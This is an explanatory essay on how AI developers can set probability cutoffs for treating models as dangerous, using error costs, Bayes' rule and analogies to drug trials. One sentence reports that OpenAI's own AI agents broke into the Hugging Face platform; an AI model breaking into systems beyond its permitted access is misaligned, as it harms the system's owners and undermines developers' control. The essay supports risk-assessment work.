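# Setting cutoffs for dangerous AI capabilities from the costs of error

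## Capability thresholds and the two ways to misclassify a model

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test each one before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The tests are rarely conclusive, but the company must still decide whether to treat the model as dangerous, because the safeguards depend on that decision. It can err by releasing a dangerous model with too little protection, or by restricting a harmless one in ways that waste users' time and cost the company money. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can help work out how strong the evidence must be to justify treating a model as dangerous, given how likely the danger is and how much harm each error would do.

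A capability threshold is a level of ability, written into a developer's safety policy or into a rule, above which the developer is to treat a model as dangerous. Classifying a model means deciding whether it is above or below that threshold, which determines the safeguards that follow. Developers mostly classify their own models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. Outside reviewers may publish comments on the company's risk reports, but they do not decide. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a similar arrangement, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's judgements and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

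### The thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. When OpenAI revised the policy, it explained that High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability "could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". The framework defines the levels separately for each area of risk. In biology and chemistry, according to the text in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it gives "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging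 Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the policy after its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers AI systems that can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For such systems, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include "classifier guards" (separate programs that read questions and answers and block the dangerous ones), exemptions for vetted users, and security controls against theft of the model. The current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, also lists recommendations for the whole industry at each threshold, some of them much stricter. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations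 unilaterally, so crossing a threshold does not by itself trigger the strictest measures in the policy's table.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. The policy is built around Critical Capability Levels, which version 3.0 defined as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set them, Google traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, such as help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that each level has its own approach to safeguards and a recommended level of security. Version 3.1 added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, as Google DeepMind (2025)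 noted in a later addition to its announcement of version 3.0. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) places these tracked levels below Google's red lines for CBRN and misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds both concern uplift, the increase in what a person can do with the model over what they could do without it. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The baseline matters because if a developer compared each model with its immediate predecessor, every increase could look so small that no model would ever cross the threshold.

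### Four outcomes and who pays for them

What the developer decides and what is true of the model combine in four ways.

| | The model has the dangerous capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer treats it as dangerous** | Correct alarm: attackers meet strong safeguards; users put up with some friction and the developer pays for the protection | False alarm: users and the developer carry the same burden, and nobody is safer for it |
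| **The developer treats it as not dangerous** | Miss: attackers meet weaker safeguards, and the victims of any attack bear most of the loss | Correct clearance: nobody loses anything beyond the price of testing |

Safeguards cause losses even when a model is correctly classified as dangerous. When OpenAI prepared to release Astra, a model with unusual hacking ability, its vice president Amelia Glaese warned that the extra security measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. The same delays would occur if Astra were harmless, but they would bring no security benefit. The loss from either error is therefore the extra loss compared with classifying the model correctly, which means leaving a harmless model alone and applying safeguards to a dangerous one. For a miss, this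 is smaller than the total damage from an attack, because safeguards would not have stopped every attacker.

The two errors also harm different people. The company itself bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through computing costs and lost customers. Its users are harmed too, including biologists and security engineers who work on defence. A miss can harm people who never used the model and had no part in the decision. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore lean towards clearing models, although the risk of lawsuits and a ruined reputation pushes the other way.

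The term "false positive" can mislead here because companies often use it for a filter that blocks an innocent question, which also happens with models that really are dangerous. In classifying models, a false alarm means judging a model dangerous when it isn't. Blocked innocent questions are one of the harms of that mistake.

### Three things that people call a threshold

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. That ability is the capability threshold. The developer can't observe it directly without letting novices try, so it estimates the probability that the model has it and acts if that probability reaches a cutoff, say 10%. The cutoff depends on how harmful a miss would be compared with a false alarm. To estimate the probability, the developer gives the model 100 questions of the kind a laboratory scientist faces when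 an experiment fails. If 60 correct answers correspond to a 10% probability, then 60 is the score cutoff.

The numbers and definitions in this example are invented, but the capability threshold, the cutoff and the score cutoff are distinct, and each can change while another stays the same. If the developer discovers that half the questions were in the model's training data, a score of 60 is weaker evidence than it seemed, so the score cutoff should rise while the cutoff stays at 10%. If new work suggests that an epidemic would be far worse than the developer had assumed, both the cutoff and the score cutoff should fall. The capability threshold changes only if someone rewrites the policy, for instance by replacing the novice with a trained virologist.

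Published policies are most explicit about the level of ability. Anthropic describes its capability thresholds at some length but says it cannot currently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them. The score cutoffs therefore remain undecided until the company has a model to judge.

OpenAI's statements about Astra show the difference between ability and probability. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, after more evaluations, the company wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. A model meets that threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to receive that designation from OpenAI. Someone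 who hears only that a model "reached the threshold" cannot tell whether the company believes the model has the capability or only cannot rule it out.

### Acting before proof

Anthropic faced the problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Until then it had released every model under ASL-2, a baseline that includes training the model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests and defending against opportunistic theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3, though it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required the higher standard. It had concluded that the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 and that Opus 4 did not need anything beyond ASL-3. In the same release, Anthropic put the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

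The decision added measures against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers check conversations in real time and block a narrow class of CBRN information, and the company pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic also counted more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are a very large file, stealing them creates unusual traffic, which gives the company a chance to notice and stop the theft.

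Anthropic's decision looks closer to compliance than to a voluntary precaution. Its announcement called the step proactive and said the policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But the announcement also described the policy as requiring the higher standard whenever the company had not determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold, so doubt alone was enough to require it. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force worked the same way. Anthropic could release a model if it was far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2 to suffice, or if it had crossed one and the company had both put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed no more. The policy gave no separate route to release for a model between these two cases, so the cautious course was to treat it as though it had crossed a threshold.

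OpenAI made a comparable choice two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. ChatGPT agent could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards. It did so while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the kind of help the High threshold describes. OpenAI called its approach precautionary.

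In both cases the company acted because it could not show that the model was safe. For Anthropic, at least, caution had fairly minor drawbacks. The new filters covered only CBRN topics and, by its own tests, added moderate computing costs. Anthropic could also remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out to lie below the threshold, whereas it could not undo a theft of the model's weights. It is harder to infer from this what a company would do on the same evidence if caution meant withholding a model. OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models.

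Treating a model as dangerous when the evidence is unclear has another drawback, which Anthropic has encountered. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reported that when the company explained the rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it argued that available biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor prove one. This made the thresholds hard to use as red lines around which to build public agreement. If a company raises the alarm whenever it is unsure, outsiders learn only that it is unsure, and a government is unlikely to act on that alone.

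Similar doubt has since spread beyond biology. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that in November Anthropic declared a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research met because of what it expected from future models, although it did not consider its newest released model to have met it. When Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon in October, it also could not rule out several thresholds, according to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

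Phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "sufficiently far below" could apply to a 2% chance of danger or a 40% one. A developer that waited for certainty would act too late, but one that acted on any doubt would classify every capable model as dangerous. The developer therefore has to choose a probability between these extremes that is high enough to justify the precaution.

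## How error costs and probabilities fix a cutoff

A developer can work out that probability from the losses in the four outcomes in the table above. Because it doesn't know whether the model has the dangerous capability, it can estimate the average loss from treating the model as dangerous and the average loss from leaving it alone, then choose the option with the lower average.

### From four losses to one probability

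In an invented example, safeguards for an AI model cost $2 million in computing, staff time and inconvenience to users, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, attackers cause an average of $132 million in damage without the safeguards and $30 million with them.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer treats it as dangerous** | 30 + 2 = 32 | 2 |
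| **The developer treats it as not dangerous** | 132 | 0 |

Compared with the correct classification, a false alarm costs a = 2 − 0 = 2, and a miss costs b = 132 − 32 = 100.

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. If the developer treats the model as dangerous, its expected loss is 32p + 2(1 − p). If it leaves the model alone, its expected loss is 132p. At p = 5%, the expected loss is 3.5 with safeguards and 6.6 without them, so the safeguards are worth having. At p = 1%, the losses are 2.3 and 1.3, so leaving the model alone is better.

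The same comparison works for any set of losses. Leaving the model alone risks a miss, at an expected cost of p × b. Treating it as dangerous risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × a. The developer should therefore treat the model as dangerous when

p × b > (1 − p) × a

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in p gives

p × (a + b) > a

p > a / (a + b)

The cutoff, p*, is a/(a + b). For the invented model it is 2/102, or just under 2%.

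Doctors and computer scientists use the same reasoning. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer applied it to deciding when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In their work, a is the harm of treating a healthy patient, and b is the benefit a sick patient loses by going untreated. Charles Elkan applied it to cost-sensitive learning, in which a program sorts cases into classes and some mistakes are worse than others.

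Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the cutoff would stay the same if both were ten times larger. A developer that cannot put a dollar figure on an epidemic can still use the formula if it judges that a miss would be about 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

Using the full 132 as the cost of a miss gives a cutoff of 1.5%, which is too low because the 132 includes 30 that the safeguards would not prevent.

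When safeguards cost the same whether or not the model is dangerous, as they do here, the cutoff is their cost divided by the damage they would prevent, 2/102, or about 2%. If they prevented only 10 of damage, the cutoff would rise to 20%. If they prevented less than 2, no probability of danger would justify them. A developer with weak safeguards should therefore require a higher probability of danger before using them, because they offer little protection for their cost, and should look for better ones.

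The formula also shows how much worse a given cutoff assumes a miss to be than a false alarm. A developer that acts only when danger is more likely than not is treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm. Acting at 10% implies that a miss is nine times as bad, and acting at 1% implies that it is 99 times as bad. A company that states the probability at which it would act therefore reveals how it weighs the two errors, even if it has never estimated their costs.

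This derivation assumes that the developer wants to minimize average loss, so that a 1% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 1 for certain. People who worry about catastrophes may not accept that. They can replace the money losses with a measure that gives large losses extra weight, which makes b larger relative to a and lowers the cutoff. The derivation is otherwise the same.

### How strong the evidence must be

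To estimate the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, a developer needs a prior as well as a test result. The prior is the probability before the test, and the result raises or lowers it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the capability is present than if it is absent. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

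In terms of odds, the cutoff is a/b, because p/(1 − p) > a/b is another way of writing the inequality above. The developer should therefore treat the model as dangerous when

likelihood ratio × prior/(1 − prior) > a/b

which is the same as

likelihood ratio > ((1 − prior)/prior) × (a/b)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm and the prior probability that a model has the dangerous capability is 10%, the critical likelihood ratio is 9 × 1/50 = 0.18. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the model lacks the capability, so the developer should treat the model as dangerous even after a somewhat reassuring result. The developer should clear it only if the result is more than about 5.6 times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

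To turn the critical ratio into a score cutoff, the developer needs to know how models score with and without the capability. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0 for models that lack the capability and 2 for models that have it. The likelihood ratio at a score x is then e^(2x − 2), so the cutoff is 1 plus half the natural logarithm of the critical ratio. With equal costs and a 50% prior, the critical ratio is 1 and the cutoff is 1.0, halfway between the two averages. With a 10% prior and a miss 50 times as costly as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to about 0.14, close to the average score of models that lack the capability.

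The lower prior of 10% alone would raise the score cutoff to 2.1, because danger is less likely, while the higher cost of a miss alone would lower it to about −0.96. The table keeps the prior at 10% and varies the cost of a miss.

| Cost of a miss as a multiple of the cost of a false alarm | Cutoff (p*) | Critical likelihood ratio | Score cutoff | Harmless models treated as dangerous | Dangerous models missed |
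|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 2.10 | 2% | 54% |
| 9 | 10% | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.18 | 0.14 | 44% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.009 | −1.36 | 91% | 0.04% |

A developer may have set its cutoff correctly even if its false-alarm rate is 44%, though its customers are unlikely to see it that way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and count each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50. With the score cutoff at 0.14, the developer catches about 97 of the dangerous models and also restricts about 399 of the 900 harmless ones. Roughly four out of five models it restricts are harmless, but its errors cost only about 560 in total. Moving the cutoff back to 1.0 would reduce the false alarms to 143 but miss about 16 dangerous models, for a total cost of about 940. Restricting every model without any test would cost 900.

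Signal detection theory, which deals with telling a faint signal from background noise, gives the same answer with a graph. The graph plots the share of dangerous models caught against the share of harmless models restricted at every score cutoff. This line is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at that score. Lowering the cutoff a little catches a few more dangerous models but also restricts a few more harmless ones. This is worthwhile while the slope is steeper than the critical ratio, so the developer should stop lowering the cutoff when the two are equal.

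Because the costs enter through a logarithm, a large error in estimating them shifts the score cutoff less than one might expect. With this test, overstating the cost of a miss tenfold lowers the cutoff by 1.15 standard deviations, which still matters because the two averages are only 2 standard deviations apart.

### Rudner's argument

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) connects the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, to the argument from inductive risk, which holds that the evidence needed to accept or reject a hypothesis should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If that is right, deciding that a model "has" or "lacks" a dangerous capability requires a judgement about how bad each error would be as well as data, even if the person deciding never thinks about the consequences of error.

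Many scientists instead use a fixed standard, calling a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Kaivanto traces this habit to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1925 called 1 in 20 a "convenient" place to draw the line. Fisher also saved space in his statistical tables by printing only a few selected values, including 5%, which helped make 5% common. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the modern theory of hypothesis tests, wrote in 1933 that the investigator must decide how to balance the two kinds of error. By 1950, however, Neyman was describing the usual procedure as fixing a small number arbitrarily.

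Scientists could answer Rudner by reporting a probability and leaving the costs to someone else. Kaivanto accepts a version of this reply, in which scientists and policymakers who all reasoned by Bayes' rule could share one probability, and each group could apply its own costs to it. The reply fails when scientists report only a verdict, and AI developers mostly publish verdicts. A company that announces that it "cannot rule out" a capability has already decided how much doubt is too much, and so has weighed the costs of error. If it also published its probability, a government or rival that disagreed about the costs could apply its own cutoff.

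### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory to settle a dispute about how to regulate AI. Supporters of the precautionary principle want governments to act before the science is certain. In response, some industry groups and think tanks advocate an innovation principle, under which governments should consider how regulation harms new technology. Both principles have weak and strong forms. Under the best-known weak form of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms are compatible because, under each, the regulator should count the costs of both errors.

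The condition at the centre of his model is the likelihood-ratio rule in other notation. The regulator should intervene when the likelihood ratio exceeds

(P(harmless)/P(harmful)) × (C_FP − C_TN)/(C_FN − C_TP)

where the four Cs are the costs of a false positive, a true negative, a false negative and a true positive. The top of the second fraction is a and the bottom is b.

Kaivanto adds the question of when the regulator should act without waiting for the test. If a miss is costly enough, the score cutoff falls so far that almost any result would lead the regulator to intervene, so it should intervene at once. Kaivanto calls this a red light. If false alarms are costly enough, or harm is improbable enough, the cutoff rises so far that almost no result would justify intervention, and the light is green. Between them is amber, where the regulator waits and monitors because the evidence could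 still change its decision.

The better the test, the more lopsided the costs must be for a red light. In the diagram that illustrates a red light, Kaivanto requires the best operating point to lie within 0.004 of the corner where the regulator always intervenes, so a harmless product has at most a 0.4% chance of a score that would clear it. For the test above, with averages 2 standard deviations apart and a prior of 10%, a miss would have to cost about 13,000 times as much as a false alarm to meet this requirement. If the averages were only half a standard deviation apart, about 39 times as much would be enough.

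A developer that thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore run the good test and act on the result. It needn't wait for the poor test, which would clear fewer than one harmless model in a thousand. When the prior is already above the cutoff, a weak test gives the developer less reason to wait, although people commonly treat weak evidence as a reason to hold off.

A test with no power produces the same distribution of scores whether or not the model has the capability. Every score then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the rule reduces to comparing the prior with the cutoff. With a cutoff of 2%, the developer should treat the model as dangerous if its prior is 10% but not if its prior is 1%, whatever the score. Anthropic came close to describing this situation in February, when it argued that biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. If that is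 so, the company's decisions about biology depend almost entirely on its prior and on how it weighs the errors.

Kaivanto concludes from the same case that people who don't trust the science treat every test as powerless, so each group decides by its own view of the costs of error. One group wants AI development shut down and another wants every restriction removed, and no new experiment would change either group's mind.

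The amber light needs care when applied to a company with a finished model. A regulator can watch a technology while it spreads slowly, but a developer that "waits" has still either released the model or held it back, and each choice has costs while it lasts. Kaivanto partly allows for this by adding the value of waiting to the cost of a miss. If a better test is likely to arrive soon, a developer that makes an irreversible release loses the chance to use it. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case, because nobody can recall the copies. A release to a few hundred customers preserves much more of that chance, and by limiting the number of possible attackers it also limits the cost of a miss while the developer learns more.

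The model excludes infinite costs. Under the strictest versions of the precautionary principle, a government must block an activity until science shows that it will do no damage. In the formula, this makes b infinite and the cutoff zero, so every AI model counts as dangerous. Kaivanto rejects such versions because they forbid any trade-off between values. He is equally critical of ignoring a risk merely because it is improbable, since a small probability multiplied by a large enough cost can still justify action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses another approach, which compares the estimated risk with a limit set in advance.

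### A cutoff for each safeguard

The costs in the formula depend on what the developer would do to a model it considered dangerous. A filter on biology questions and a decision never to release the model protect against the same danger, but their costs differ greatly, so a probability high enough to justify one may be far too low to justify the other. Kaivanto concludes that it makes no sense to ask when precaution is justified without specifying the precaution.

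For the invented model, the filters cost 2 and leave attackers able to do 30 of damage. Suppose the developer could instead restrict the model to vetted customers, which costs 10 in lost business and inconvenience but leaves only 10 of damage. The expected losses are then as follows.

| Probability that the model has the capability | No safeguards | Filters | Vetted customers only |
|---|---|---|---|
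| 1% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.2 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 66.0 | 17.0 | 15.0 |

Restricting access is better than doing nothing above a probability of about 8%, because it costs 10 and prevents 122 of damage, and 10 divided by 122 is 8.2%. But at 10%, filters are better still. Restricted access beats filters only above 40%, because it costs 8 more and prevents 20 more damage. The developer therefore has two cutoffs, 2% for adding filters and 40% for restricting access. Someone who compared each safeguard only with doing nothing would restrict access at 8% instead of 40%. Kaivanto avoids this by adding a second step, in which the regulator compares the net benefits of all the interventions that pass the first test. He adds that the regulator has to cost combinations of interventions separately, because their effects may not add up.

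Safeguards can also cause harm. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Some of the replacements proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The replacements also contributed to global warming. This harm occurs whether or not the original danger was real, so it raises the cost of a false alarm and reduces the benefit of a correct one. Both effects raise the cutoff. An AI filter could cause similar harm by stopping a security engineer from finding a flaw before an attacker does.

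Published policies tend to attach several safeguards to one capability threshold. Anthropic's ASL-3, for example, includes both filters and security against theft. Users notice the filters much more than the security, so the two have different false-alarm costs and should have different cutoffs. A single trigger will usually be too early for one safeguard or too late for another. Comparing error costs does not justify bundling safeguards, though a simple rule is easier to follow and check.

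Kaivanto doubts that anyone can identify the costs for a general-purpose model, because its possible uses are open-ended. A developer can still use the formula to see which costs to look for. A field where the numbers exist can show what the formula does with them.

### The method in drug approval

A clinical trial can mislead a drug regulator into approving a drug that doesn't work, which exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, or into rejecting one that does. Approving a useless drug corresponds to a false alarm, because in both cases someone acts on an effect that isn't there, and rejecting a useful drug corresponds to a miss. By convention, trials limit the chance that a useless drug passes to 2.5% and recruit enough patients to give a useful one about an 80% chance of passing.

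Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked what these error rates would be if regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chose them to minimise harm to patients. They counted only harm to health and left out money. Their inputs were:

- **The harm from a useless drug.** They set this at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. The figure comes from national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment, and they used it for every disease.
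- **The harm from rejecting a useful drug.** This is the severity of the disease. They added deaths to the years that patients live with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it.
- **The number of patients.** Both kinds of harm grow in proportion to it.
- **The prior.** They gave the drug an even chance of working, in line with the principle that doctors should randomise patients only when they don't know which treatment is better.
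- **The harm done by the trial.** Patients in the trial may be taking a useless drug. If the drug works, every extra patient recruited delays it for everyone else.

They then searched for the trial size and pass mark that together minimized expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. The table shows seven of them. The middle column applies the formula a/(a + b) to their two costs, a calculation that is not in their paper. Approval does less harm than rejection when the probability that the treatment works is above this value.

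| Disease | Severity | Cutoff for approval | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 9% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 12.5% | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 13% | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 28% | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 37% | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 58% | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 64% | 1.1% |

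A drug with a one-in-ten chance of working is worth trying for someone dying of pancreatic cancer, but not for most men with prostate cancer, who have other treatments and often many years to live. The conventional 2.5% cutoff is therefore too strict for the first disease and too lax for the second. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), the published version of the study, gives ranges instead of single figures: 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

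These results come from the same likelihood-ratio rule. With an even prior, the critical ratio for pancreatic cancer is 0.07/0.71, or about 0.1. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which puts the average results for a useless and a useful drug about 2.8 standard deviations apart. The formula then gives a score cutoff of 0.60. The paper reports 0.587, and the difference is probably due to rounding in the published costs. The same calculation for prostate cancer gives 2.25, which matches the paper.

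Montazerhodjat and Lo also asked what disease would make it best to run a conventional trial, with a 2.5% error rate and a 90% chance of passing a useful drug. The disease would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied. The convention makes sense for a rare and mild illness, but regulators apply it to common and deadly ones. Outsiders could similarly examine an AI developer's rule by working out what costs would make it sensible and whether those costs are realistic.

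The results depend on the inputs, and the even prior is the most doubtful of these. If a pancreatic cancer drug had a 20% chance of working instead of 50%, and the trial stayed the same size, the best error rate would fall by about half, to 14%. That is still more than five times the convention, so the main conclusion holds. For heart disease, where the best rate is already close to 2.5%, the same change would reverse the conclusion and make the convention too lax. Using one figure for the side effects of every drug is also crude, and the authors suggest replacing it with data from earlier phases of each trial.

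### Which of these inputs exist for AI

AI developers have far less data. The cost of a false alarm is the easiest input to estimate, because a company can measure what its filters cost to run and how many customers leave. But those figures cover only the company's own losses and leave out, for example, the value of the research that its filters prevented. The cost of a miss has no equivalent of the burden-of-disease study. Pancreatic cancer kills a predictable number of people every year, whereas an epidemic started with an AI model's help would be a new kind of event, so a developer has to estimate its size from epidemic modeling or experts' opinions.

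The number of people affected influences the cutoff differently for AI models than for drugs. In the drug studies, it multiplies both costs and so largely cancels out. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the number of patients hardly affected the best error rate once it exceeded about 200,000. With an AI model, the cost of a false alarm grows with the number of legitimate users, but the cost of a miss depends on how many attackers there are and how many people they could hurt. A popular model and an obscure one with the same abilities could therefore have different cutoffs.

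AI developers can at least form a prior. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that the FDA describes a prior as information from before the study, while critics often describe it as a subjective belief. AI developers have some information of that kind, such as how the previous model performed and how much more computing power went into the new one. They lack a long record of earlier cases with known outcomes, like the one drug companies have from decades of trials.

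The hardest input to obtain for an AI test may be the two bell curves, one for scores from models that lack the dangerous capability and one for scores from models that have it. Drug trials provide the equivalent almost automatically. A trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, so statisticians know what results look like when a drug has no effect and can calculate how a useful drug would change them. An AI developer has plenty of older models that clearly lacked the capability, but hardly any confirmed to have it.

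## How far test results shift the probability of danger

A developer has to estimate the prior probability that a model is dangerous from earlier models, the pace of improvement and people's forecasts, then update that estimate with each test result. Some results change the probability a lot and others hardly change it, so a developer that confuses the two may clear a dangerous model because it passed a test that could not have detected the danger.

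### Where a prior comes from

The prior probability that a new model is dangerous naturally starts from the estimate for the previous model. Suppose a developer's tests left a 1% probability that its last model had a dangerous capability, and it thinks the new, larger model has a 10% chance of having gained the capability if the last one lacked it. The prior for the new model is then 1% + (99% × 10%), or about 11%. Nearly all of that comes from the estimated chance of a gain between models, so reusing the old 1% would seriously understate the probability of danger.

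The developer can estimate the jump from how fast scores on standard benchmarks have been rising. But if a high biology score has already raised the prior, the developer can't count that score again as a test result.

Earlier results also tend to understate what earlier models could do. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model testers who estimate a system's danger from the most dangerous thing they got it to do, so the estimate can be too low but not too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd), where r is the sensitivity of the tests and d is how far past the threshold the system has gone. The chance is zero at the threshold and reaches 63% only when r × d = 1. If the tests for higher levels are weak, testers therefore notice the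 crossing late.

Forecasts can fill some of the gaps, and a 2025 laboratory trial provided a rare check on them. The trial gave novices a demanding set of biology tasks, with or without help from AI models. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people how many novices would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
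|---|---|---|
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (30), median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast of the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the other two groups. This was a single trial with small groups, so it can't settle whom a developer should ask, but it does suggest caution about priors that come only from subject specialists. Forecasters also don't always err in the same direction. Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have tended to rise faster than most forecasters expected.

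### Why a failure proves less than a success

In an invented example, testers elicit a dangerous ability from only half the models that have it, and 1% of models without it pass the test by luck. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by 50, but a failure only about halves them. If the probability of danger is 10% before the test, it rises to 85% after a pass and falls to 5.3% after a failure. If missing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is a probability of about 2%, so the developer should treat the model as dangerous even if it fails the test.

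Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. If the testers in the example could elicit the ability from 90% of the models that have it, the probability after a pass would hardly change, at 91%, but the probability after a failure would fall from 5.3% to 1.1%, which is low enough to clear the model.

Elicitation often falls short of a model's full ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices written and computer-based biology problems. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models working alone often beat the novices using them. A developer that had tested only the novices would have underestimated what the models could do.

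Elicitation can also improve after release, when users build new tools around a model. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers must therefore show a large margin of safety before claiming that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute similarly advises less confidence in such claims as test results approach the threshold.

Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence than passing it. *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post from the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that many existing tests are so easy that an AI that fails is probably safe, while one that passes may still not be dangerous. Suppose 98% of dangerous models pass an easy test, and so do 40% of harmless ones. If the prior probability of danger is 10%, a failure lowers it to 0.4%, but a pass raises it only to 21%. Easy tests are good for clearing weak models, but once every new model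 passes them, the developer needs harder ones, and failing a harder test is weaker evidence of safety.

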